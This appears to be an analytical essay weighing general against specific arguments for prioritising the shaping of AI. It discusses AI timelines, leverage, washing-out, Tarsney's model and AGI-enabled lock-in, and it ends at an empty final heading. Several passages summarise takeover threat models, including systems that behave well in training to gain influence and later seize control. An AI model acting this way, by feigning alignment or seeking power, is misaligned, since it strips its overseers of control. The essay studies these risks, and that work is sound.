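# General and specific arguments that shaping AI matters for the long-run future

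## What makes an argument for shaping AI general or specific?

Many people who want to improve the very long-run future think that influencing how artificial intelligence develops is one of the best ways to do it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on their careers, has argued for this view, and such arguments have influenced millions of dollars of philanthropic spending and many people's careers. But people accept the conclusion for different reasons, which have different weak points. Some argue that AI will transform the world, so anyone who can influence AI can influence what comes after. Others have a particular disaster in mind, such as AI systems with the wrong goals taking power from humans, and can explain how it would happen and what harm it would do.

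Both kinds of argument have their background in longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists hold that people living centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people today can change how those lives go. The last claim is the hardest to establish, and the arguments about shaping AI are meant to support it.

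Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out this definition for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, along with a more detailed version. Under the detailed version, AI would count if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a revolution; if it could do most of the paid work that people did in 2016, at a similar cost; or if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drove the transition itself. AI does not have to match humans at everything to meet these criteria, so a system that was superb at designing experiments but poor at most other things might qualify. The bar is still very high. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy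 means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction would qualify, but so would a world in which humans survive and never again have a say in what happens. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a similar definition, adapted from the philosopher Toby Ord, and points out that it is hard to make exact. If the value at stake is that of the best future still open to humanity, a permanent dictatorship destroys nothing, because the dictator could always choose to be kind. If it is the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not resolve this, but the cases that matter most here are not borderline.

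### Clarke's two examples

The AI governance researcher Sam Clarke drew the distinction between general and specific arguments in a short post. Clarke (2021), in *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, gave an example of each. The highly specific argument has three premises:

1. It is plausible that transformative AI will arrive this century.
2. If it does, a scenario broadly similar to the one in Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* is plausible.
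3. In that scenario, the long-term future loses most of its value.

The highly general argument has two:

1. It is plausible that transformative AI will arrive this century.
2. If it does, shaping it is probably one of humanity's best bets for improving the long-term future.

Both examples share a premise about when transformative AI will arrive. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, and treated that as a claim that needed a long defence. The examples differ on what follows from its arrival.

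In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) tells a story in two parts. In the slow part, machine learning makes society far better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces drive down reported crime, companies drive up profit, and wealth on paper grows, while actual safety and people's actual control over resources fall behind. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the sudden part, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. Behaving well in training helps them gain influence, so training does not weed them out. They remain useful and look harmless until a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a chain of failures after which humans cannot regain control.

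Clarke's premise about lost value fits the sudden breakdown better than the slow drift. At the end of the slow story, human values survive as one force among many, and Christiano allows that people could reasonably dispute whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Basing the specific argument on the slow story therefore requires a further argument about value. Christiano later gave estimates for failure in general, guessing on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure already accounts for the chance that nothing goes wrong. For a complete failure, Christiano estimated a loss close to, but below, 100%.

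### Between the two ends

Clarke's examples sit near the ends of a scale, and much of the best-known writing falls between them. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) argues that humans might build autonomous systems much more intelligent than themselves, with conflicting goals, and so become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This is an argument about AI takeover, a future in which AI systems with goals that are bad by human standards make the most consequential decisions. Takeover is one risk among many, so the argument is not fully general. Ngo also concedes that much of the reasoning would no longer apply if the field moved away from machine learning. But the argument is not fully specific either, because Ngo does not single out one of the many ways a takeover could happen.

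Clarke puts Carlsmith's report in the same region. Its six-step argument concerns systems that seek power their designers never meant them to have, and it does not depend on a sudden jump in ability or on a single system coming to dominate the world. Carlsmith calls this "a very specific type of worry". Both descriptions are fair, because the argument is more specific than the claim that AI will matter a great deal but more general than Christiano's story.

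An argument could be more specific than Christiano's story. One commenter on Clarke's post objected to the label "highly specific" because the essay contains two scenarios and leaves much of each to the imagination. Clarke's earlier work supports the objection. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven published stories by how suddenly AI improves, how many systems take over and what goals those systems have, and they counted the two halves of Christiano's essay as separate stories. A fully specific argument would rest on a complete threat model, an account of every step from AI development to catastrophe.

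Arguments towards the general end vary more than Clarke's single example suggests. Garfinkel (2018) reconstructs what may be the most general one, the "AI is a big deal" argument, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* The argument is that the future matters most, technology will make it very different, AI stands out among technologies, and so people should work on AI. *A survey of the potential long term impacts of AI* (2022) is a little less general. It covers five areas in which AI could have lasting effects, good or bad: scientific progress, conflict and cooperation, power and inequality, how societies reason and solve problems, and the values that steer the future.

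### What detail costs

Every extra detail in a story is one more thing that has to be true. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every way for both to be true is also a way for A to be true. The two sides are equal only if B is certain to hold whenever A does.

People readily break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. In the same paper, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement"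 as more probable than "bank teller". Experts made such errors too, and some of the errors involved political forecasts. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the point to futurists, whose predictions can seem more plausible with every added detail while becoming less probable. Christiano accepts this: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

Some invented numbers illustrate how this applies to Clarke's specific argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives this century and, if it does, a 20% chance that AI systems with unintended goals take control by some route. The overall chance of takeover is then 16%. If routes resembling Christiano's account for 40% of that probability, their share is 6.4%. Suppose also that any takeover has an 80% chance of destroying most of the future's value. The probability of losing that value is then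 about 13% through takeover by any route, including about 5% through routes resembling Christiano's. Proving that Christiano's routes are impossible would remove those 5 percentage points but leave at least the other 8.

A low final probability does not by itself defeat a specific argument. Clarke's premises are about what is plausible, and a 5% chance of losing most of the future's value would be an enormous expected loss. The estimate can also be too low. Carlsmith, who multiplied six conditional probabilities, warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises can lower the product for no good reason. The product is also only a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. As a partial check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and again arrived at about 5%. The number of premises is a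 poor guide to how detailed an argument is.

### What the general argument adds

The general argument needs a claim that the specific one does not, which is that people can influence the outcome of transformative AI for the better, and can do more good this way than through most other causes. Removing Christiano's scenario and how bad it would be from the specific argument leaves only the claim that transformative AI may well arrive this century, and nothing about what to do follows from that. Because the general argument has to add a claim as well as drop details, it may be less probable than the specific one.

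Clarke's specific example contains no such claim. It ends with the loss of most of the future's value and leaves open whether anybody could prevent it. Carlsmith also explicitly sets aside which interventions could lower the risk and how they compare with work on other problems.

Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose a programme of safety research would cut the 5% risk by a tenth, or about half a percentage point, and that the same money spent on preventing pandemics would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.3 points. The safety research is then the better use of the money. Now suppose the research would cut the 5% risk by only a hundredth, or 0.05 points. The disaster is as probable as before and every premise of Clarke's specific argument still holds, but preventing pandemics is now a much better use of the money. Unless there is a more effective way to shape AI, the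 key premise of the general argument no longer holds.

So neither of Clarke's examples, as written, implies the other, and the conjunction rule doesn't show which is more probable. It does once we add the premise missing from the specific argument, that work against this particular scenario is among humanity's best bets. Preventing the scenario is one way of shaping AI, so the completed specific argument implies the general conclusion, which must be at least as probable. But this ordering follows from the rules of probability and adds no evidence for either argument. If someone's only grounds for thinking that AI can be steered are four or five particular scenarios, their general argument has only the support those scenarios jointly give it.

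Clarke complains that some critics overlook these distinctions. They point out that researchers disagree widely about which risk scenarios are plausible, and treat this as a refutation of the whole case for shaping AI, when it counts against only one kind of argument. Clarke also criticizes discussions that are too vague about how AI would lead to catastrophe.

Clarke's own view is that the strongest case available is fairly general, along the lines of Karnofsky's "most important century" series of essays, which argues that transformative AI could make this century the most consequential in human history. Yet the introductory material of effective altruism, the movement in which much of this debate takes place, tended to lead with the alignment problem, and sometimes with one particular story about a self-improving superintelligence. Clarke wanted that to change. (Commenters agreed about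 the strength of the general case but disputed whether it could guide anyone's work.)

Clarke is right about the logic, but falling back on a more general case has a drawback. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, recounts how the arguments for prioritising AI have already changed once. Early writers relied on a sudden jump in the abilities of a single system, and people who prioritise AI have since offered several quite different arguments. Carlsmith sees more continuity, and thinks the basic worry about powerful agents with bad objectives has stayed much the same. Garfinkel suggests watching for "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, because this may be a sign of motivated reasoning. Retreating to the general argument is legitimate when there are independent grounds for its claim about influence, but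 otherwise it only makes the case harder to refute.

### Four tests

The general argument needs what Garfinkel calls leverage. A person has leverage over something if more than one result is possible, the result is likely to last, and they can foresee which result would be better. These three conditions, together with the question of probability, are four tests for an argument anywhere on the scale from general to specific.

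1. Is the mechanism probable? For a specific argument this is the chance that the described chain of events occurs. For a general one it is the chance that AI changes the world in some way that matters for the long run.
2. Would its effects last? A biased hiring program does real harm, and people can do something about it, but its effects may wash out: they may fade until they no longer change the expected value of the distant future.
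3. Can anyone tell which direction is better? A decision on whether AI systems should have legal rights might shape the next thousand years, and still leave people today with no grounds for saying which answer would turn out well. Philosophers call that condition cluelessness.
4. Can work change the outcome? This is tractability, the difference that a given amount of extra effort makes. A disaster that nobody can avert gives nobody a reason to work on it, however likely it is.

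An argument has to pass all four tests, because a near-zero score on any one leaves little reason to act. Specific arguments tend to be weakest on probability. General arguments pass that test fairly easily but have difficulty with direction and tractability, since it is hard to know which way to push, or whether pushing would help, without some idea of what might go wrong.

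## If AI will transform the world, can people steer the result?

In 2018 Garfinkel accepted most of the "AI is a big deal" argument: the future matters most, technology will transform it, and AI stands out among the technologies likely to do so. If machines can eventually do everything better than people, the world will look very different. But he denied that these premises support the usual conclusion, that working on AI is a good way to influence the long-run future.

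A technology can be hugely important without giving anyone much influence over its effects. The wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity all changed the world, yet Garfinkel finds it very difficult to imagine what an individual could have done early in their development that would have been both lasting and foreseeably good. Writers on AI often compare it to the industrial revolution to convey how much is at stake, but the comparison can also weaken the case for trying to shape AI. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted to make industrialisation go well, in a way that would still matter today, could perhaps have done very little.

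Two invented examples show the difficulty. Suppose the Englishman persuades a mill owner to shorten the working day. The workers benefit, but the mill eventually closes, and today's working hours depend on later laws and bargains. Or suppose he promotes coal to save the forests from being cut down for fuel. This might have lasting effects, but nobody in 1780 knew that burning coal would warm the climate, so he could not have known whether he was helping.

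The analogy is imperfect, though its weaknesses do not show that anyone can steer AI. Failing to think of a useful action does not prove that there was none, and Garfinkel claims only that it is "not clear" the Englishman could have done much. The Englishman also did not know that an industrial revolution was under way, whereas people have argued about the consequences of advanced AI for decades. And one Englishman is a poor comparison for a government, or for a company that trains the most capable AI systems.

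Tobias Baumann, whose main concern is preventing extreme suffering in the future, draws a similar parallel with electricity in *Summary of my views on AI risk*. Electricity had a large impact, but shaping its development was arguably not a top priority for altruists of the time. Baumann says the parallel applies if advanced AI does not quickly produce a steady state, in which values stop evolving because a single AI system has taken control. Baumann considers a quick steady state possible but expects a long period in which many actors with different goals share power. Baumann grants that AI might still offer a lot of leverage if it develops gradually.

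Garfinkel, too, remained fairly optimistic about work on AI, because no cause offers much assurance of improving the distant future, and one with plausible ways of doing so is already better than most. The work was also extremely neglected in 2018, when probably fewer than a hundred people were working on technical safety or governance with the very long term in mind. Neglect is a weaker reason now that funders have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. And the plausible ways of having an impact come from particular worries, such as war or accidents with powerful systems, rather than from the general claim that AI is a big deal.

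### Karnofsky's "most important century"

The best-known attempt to get from importance to influence is Holden Karnofsky's series *The Most Important Century*, which appeared on the blog Cold Takes in 2021. The main argument has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do everything that humans now do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky calls this PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".
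2. Scientific and economic progress becomes explosive.
3. Humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Digital people, meaning conscious minds that run as software, might take their place, or misaligned AI systems might.
4. The new main force builds extremely stable civilisations across the galaxy.

The explosion depends on a feedback loop. For most of economic history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. A couple of hundred years ago the loop broke, because extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restore it, because extra resources would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

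Karnofsky illustrates the loop with an imaginary machine that copies people. At first, 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year. They use every 10 units to make one copy, and their 5 new ideas raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, which is 15.5% more than in the first year. If the number of ideas stays proportional to the number of people, output grows by 16.6% the following year, and the growth rate keeps rising.

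None of this answers Garfinkel's objection, because explosive progress would make AI more important without showing that people can steer the result. The answer is that humans could lose their place as the main force in events. After the industrial revolution, humans still ran the world, and each generation could revise what the last one had done. If AI systems or digital people take over, later generations of humans may not be able to do this, so how the handover happens could matter permanently. Stable galactic civilisations would make its effects last even longer, if lock-in on that scale is possible.

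Karnofsky also replies more directly to the 1780 example, arguing that actions in earlier centuries did affect the future, but in much more chaotic and unpredictable ways than actions close to the transition. That may be true, but the Englishman was close to a transition himself, the start of industrialisation, and still could not have foreseen how his choices would affect the twenty-first century. Being close to the AI transition only helps if the transition has permanent results, so that nobody has to predict much beyond it.

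The argument also leaves open how people should try to influence AI. In his summary, *The “most important century” blog post series*, Karnofsky says people can affect the outcome if they understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions, which he calls "a big 'if.'" The series describes two outlooks that often recommend opposite actions. People who stress caution want to slow AI down and build trust between the major powers, because they fear rushed and misaligned systems. Those who stress competition want a country or company they trust to develop the technology first, which may mean speeding it up. Karnofsky leans towards caution but takes both outlooks seriously, and is unsure which is more helpful, "if either is".

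The first step has a further problem. Karnofsky concedes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that the argument needs nearly complete automation and that the series never shows how AI could achieve it. An AI system might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them and then have to wait for regulators. Even if AI automated 99% of what science requires, the last 1% might still delay the whole process.

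How much it would hold things up depends on how long the remaining work takes. If a fraction s of a project's time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, then even if AI does the rest instantly,

greatest possible speed-up = 1/s.

If s is 1%, a project could go up to a hundred times faster. If growing cells, running trials and waiting for permits take up 40% of the time, it could go at most two and a half times faster. Karnofsky replies that AI would not have to automate the whole economy. Automating the design and production of computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes might be enough. The reply is reasonable, but as Karnofsky admits, the series does not show that such a loop would avoid every bottleneck.

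This weakness undermines the claim about influence more than the claim about importance. AI that automated most research could easily be as important as the industrial revolution and still leave humans in charge. It would then be transformative in the same way as steam or electricity, so Garfinkel's objection would apply again.

"Most important" is also too vague a label to test. Karnofsky offers two senses of it, one for humanity and one for all intelligent life in the galaxy. If PASTA arrives this century, Karnofsky gives the first at least a 50% chance and the second at least 25%. But neither comes with a measure for comparing one century with another. If importance means how much the world changes, a very important century may offer nobody any leverage. If it means how much people can foreseeably improve the future, the label already contains the claim that needs proof. Karnofsky says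 the phrase is mainly a "wake-up call", and would still think the general idea right if this century turned out not to be the most important. That is fair enough for a wake-up call, but it makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis. (How unlikely it is that anyone lives at such a special time is a separate dispute.)

### When transformative AI might arrive

In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These figures drew mainly on "biological anchors", a method that compares the computing power people will be able to afford with rough estimates of what training a transformative system would require. One estimate is based on the size of the human brain, and a very high one on all the computation animal brains have performed during evolution. The method ignores many obstacles and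 possible breakthroughs, so Karnofsky used it to set rough bounds. Karnofsky thought a probability above 50% by 2036 was hard to defend.

Later forecasts range from a few years to several decades. The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, says in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years.

In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would transform the world over decades, not months or years.

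These forecasts are not directly comparable because AI could begin to improve itself years before it changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

AI has also become useful for much harder work. In 2021, Karnofsky's examples of AI already proving valuable were voice recognition, translation and search. According to the AI Futures Project, Microsoft's chief executive has since said that AI writes 30% of the company's code. The project expects such figures only to rise. Baumann's earlier estimate that advanced AI had a very small probability of arriving within 10 or 20 years is now hard to defend. But a computer can test code quickly, and programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow, so success in programming is only weak evidence that AI can get past the bottlenecks in the sciences. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor list in *At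 a glance* uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

The premise that transformative AI may well arrive this century is much better supported than it was in 2018 or 2021. People can reasonably disagree about whether it will take three years or thirty, but the general argument doesn't depend on which is right.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), the best-known advocates of a slower timetable, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to spread through society as other powerful technologies have.

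Their main reason is that better AI models do not change the world on their own. Companies must turn them into products, people must learn to use the products, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage can only happen so fast. The Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* gives the precedent of electric motors, which appeared in the late 1800s and took about fifty years to transform factory production. IMF (2025) described AI's contribution to productivity so far as modest and likewise expected its full benefits to require new ways of organising work.

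A large number of users does not prove that AI has spread far. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They therefore expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep growing quickly, and a breakthrough in the laboratory would not refute their view. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

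The AI Futures Project, which expects this, also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, when the boldest users will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for detecting sepsis, but doctors can use ChatGPT without asking anyone. The companies that build AI matter most in this account because they face little regulation and adopt their own latest models immediately. If those models speed up AI research, AI's abilities could increase rapidly while hospitals and courts are still using older software.

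The two sides' figures for doctors' use of AI differ widely because they measure different uses. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decision-making" could include anything from looking up a dose to choosing a treatment, and a second opinion is only one use, so neither figure shows how much AI has changed medicine.

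Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor blame safety, because developers could not release thousands of unproven cars just to collect data faster. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that the machines learned inefficiently and that future ones may not. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has spent sixteen years learning how the physical world behaves. More efficient learning also would not remove every delay, because a trial of a drug's effects over five years takes five years to run.

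The AI Futures Project has the better case about AI companies, where adoption is quick and a feedback loop could start, but Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about most of the economy. Neither side denies that AI will transform the world, and even a transformation that takes several decades could happen this century.

The dispute matters more for whether people can steer AI's effects. Because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, Narayanan and Kapoor see "many points of leverage" for individuals, organisations and governments. For example, a hospital can reject a tool, and a legislature can change the rules on liability. This is encouraging for the next few decades, but it falls short of leverage in Garfinkel's sense, which requires lasting effects. Having more chances to correct course also gives later generations more chances to undo what was done. Narayanan and Kapoor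 do not try to look that far ahead. They think someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

The AI Futures Project describes a future in which a few companies and governments might make irreversible decisions. Each decision could matter far more, but decision-makers would have less time to think, and most people would have no say. A faster transformation might therefore concentrate influence without giving the average donor or researcher any more of it.

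### Does a stronger first premise help the second?

A higher probability of transformative AI does increase the expected value of work that would help if it arrived. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives this century, and let v be the average effect of some piece of work on the long-run future if it does. If the work has no effect otherwise, its expected value is

p × v.

Raising p from two in three to 95% increases this product by about 43%, but if v is close to zero, the product stays close to zero. And v can be negative, for example if the work speeds up a dangerous race. In that case, greater confidence that AI is coming makes the work look worse.

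The evidence that has raised p might also affect v. Safety researchers in 2026 can run experiments on highly capable systems, whereas their predecessors had to guess what such systems would be like. That should help them foresee the effects of their work. But if AI arrives within a few years, they have less time to finish that work, and governments have less time to pass laws or reach agreements. The commercial and military rivalry that makes AI likely to arrive soon also makes it harder for any one company or country to hold back. So news of faster progress could raise or lower v, and a forecast of when AI will arrive isn't enough to determine which.

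People who firmly assume that AI will transform the world can also overlook one way to steer the result. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, accuses much of the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities, of technological determinism. This is the assumption that technology advances inevitably. In the paper's account, people first suppose that AGI may arrive and then treat its arrival as a fixed constraint on every other policy. They stop discussing whether to build it at all, although laws and public choices could promote or prevent it.

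This goes too far as a criticism of forecasting in general. A forecast can allow for the chance that governments stop AI, and Karnofsky put the chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century at one in three. But Loi and colleagues identify a real danger in moving from "AI will probably come" to "AI will come whatever anyone does". If governments can still delay AGI or choose not to build it, that decision may influence the future more than anything people could do after AGI arrives. Whether they should do either depends on whether AI's effects on the world would be good or bad, which the big-deal argument does not address.

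## Can decisions about AI have effects that last?

According to the washing-out objection, the effects of decisions about AI will eventually fade, as those of nearly all earlier decisions have. Laws lapse, companies fail, and later generations change their minds. If the effects of AI decisions fade too, those decisions may still deserve attention for the sake of people alive now and their grandchildren, but nobody can use them to shape the distant future.

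Some historical evidence supports the objection. Garfinkel granted in 2018 that the design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War seem to have had long-lasting effects. But he saw very few cases in which effects had lasted for centuries, and fewer still in which people could have predicted what would be good. The most prominent exceptions were choices about major religions, which have lasted for thousands of years. Garfinkel doubted that anyone would make irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was rapid.

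The US Constitution is a borderline case. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would not entirely wear out for thousands of years, and warned that a bad start would be very hard to correct. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls these remarks prophetic. But the institutions have lasted only about 240 years so far, and because people quote Adams for having predicted well, his success is weak evidence that founders can usually foresee the lasting effects of their decisions.

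### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) writes that he knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead, so nobody can directly check how accurate people are at that range. He instead asks how quickly the effects of work on the distant future would have to fade for that work to stop being worthwhile.

Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into some better state, S, in the hope that it will stay there. Such an attempt is valuable in the long run only if S would last and the state the world would otherwise have been in would also have lasted. For example, a campaign might persuade a country to pass an AI safety law in 2030 that it would otherwise have passed in 2035. Even if the law stands for a thousand years, the campaign only gave the country five extra years of it.

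Tarsney models both kinds of failure as "exogenous nullifying events", random later events after which it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. A negative event destroys S, as when a war ends a civilisation that an earlier effort had saved. A positive event brings S about even if the original effort failed. "Exogenous" means that the original choice does not affect how likely these events are. If they happen at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

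His example is a philanthropist with $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, the money would buy about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Tarsney calls this amount of value one valon. The philanthropist could instead try to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the value of doing so is

p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r.

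Here p is the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, v is the value a surviving civilisation produces each year after that, and T is the number of years it could keep producing that value.

Tarsney deliberately chooses numbers unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, its chances of surviving would improve by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets v at 600,000 valons a year, roughly the value of the world's population today, and T at 500 million years, after which the Earth may be too hot to live on.

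Now suppose there is one nullifying event every million years on average, so that r is 0.000001. The last part of the formula comes to almost exactly 1,000,000 years, and the grant is worth

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 600,000 × 1,000,000 = 0.012 valons.

The long-term grant produces 120 years of healthy life, compared with 10,000 from the public health programme. The programme produces more than 80 times as much, even though the grant's effect would last a million years on average.

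Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumptions | Highest r at which the long-term grant wins | Average time between nullifying events |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays in the solar system, with the numbers above | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| The same, but p is one in ten billion and v is 100 times higher | 0.006 | 170 years |
| Humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |

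Settling the stars makes such a difference because the volume of space humanity occupies would grow with the cube of time, and the resources in it would grow roughly as fast.

Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Tarsney calculates that the long-term grant is worth about 47 valons even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. But nearly all of this value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, in which the grant has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Tarsney and many others are uneasy about decisions that depend on such small probabilities.

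Survival is also a favourable example. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values, because later generations can more easily undo them, or make them anyway if the first attempt fails. Apart from preventing extinction, most of what people hope to achieve by shaping AI is of this kind. With r at 1% a year, the effect of a new AI regulator or treaty would last a century on average, and the distant future would barely affect the calculation.

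### Taking away the causes of change

The main reply to the washing-out objection is that r can fall. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or a drought or a new weapon upset their plans. Advanced AI might remove many of these causes.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made this case in *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report on the website of the research organisation Forethought. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a serious chance afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. For example, if one country came to dominate the others, its victory could settle much about the future even if its system of government later changed many times. The report pays special attention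 to the lock-in of values, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt values outside that range.

The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Imagine that after the arrival of AGI one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It could do so in four steps:

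1. It trains an AGI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the system the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the government, or it might act as a supreme court for police and military robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many different places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
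4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original and uses it to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. Human courts have to interpret a text whose authors are dead, and each generation of judges reads it a little differently.

Storing copies protects against gradual damage as well as disasters. Suppose each of three copies of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an error at a given place. If a computer compares the copies every year and restores whatever two of them agree on, an error survives only when at least two copies go wrong in the same place that year. The chance of that is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. More copies and more frequent checks would reduce it further. Handwritten manuscripts and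 oral traditions have no comparable way to correct errors, so errors in them build up.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original would be in every copy, so comparing them would not reveal it. An unchanged AGI might also apply its constitution in unexpected ways to a world its designers never imagined. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the first step reliably, and a ruler who got the goal slightly wrong might lock in something that nobody wanted. This is a reason to doubt that anyone could lock in a chosen constitution, but a much weaker reason to doubt that something would last.

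Decisions about AI may have lasting effects even without a single dominant power. MacAskill suggests that two rival countries could build military and police systems that enforce a treaty between them, as long as each could inspect the other's systems and verify their goals. That would require much better methods for understanding what goes on inside an AI system.

### MacAskill's other mechanisms

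MacAskill thinks AI could make effects last in several ways besides constitutions. Some of these would give people more control over the future. If technology ended ageing, or if people could run as software, the same individuals might stay in power indefinitely. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Even rulers who died could shape what came after them, because most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers could decide what those minds valued. A dictator would not need to spy on a population designed to be loyal. Values could also be fixed this way in a free society. Parents and companies might design new minds to share the moral opinions of the day, and younger generations would then stop correcting their elders. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could choose never to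 doubt again, and social pressure might lead others to make some of their own views unshakeable.

Other developments would make disruption rarer. Once scientists have discovered nearly everything, new inventions will no longer upset the balance of power. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. Conquest might also end, either because one power dominates or because defence has become much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defenders might have this advantage in space. If nobody can capture a settled star system, whoever claims it first may keep it for good, and the rules for dividing up the stars could matter for as long as anyone lives there.

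He also argues that people would use these powers if they had them. Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs, and some have succeeded. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Its disappearance has lasted more than six centuries, which suggests that it is easier to destroy something permanently than to make it last.

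MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, and thinks most of the fall will come from things other than extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean of 50, which is 2,500. If there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the outcome completely, and the odds otherwise stay even, the expected variance at the end of the century is a third lower. It would also be a third lower if events were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in one direction or the other.

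The figure is a personal judgement, and it measures how much will be settled, not how much anyone can influence. A coin toss that decided whether the future was worth 0 or 100 would eliminate all the variance but give nobody any leverage. MacAskill knows this, and looks for effects that meet conditions similar to those Garfinkel sets for leverage.

### Lock-in escape velocity

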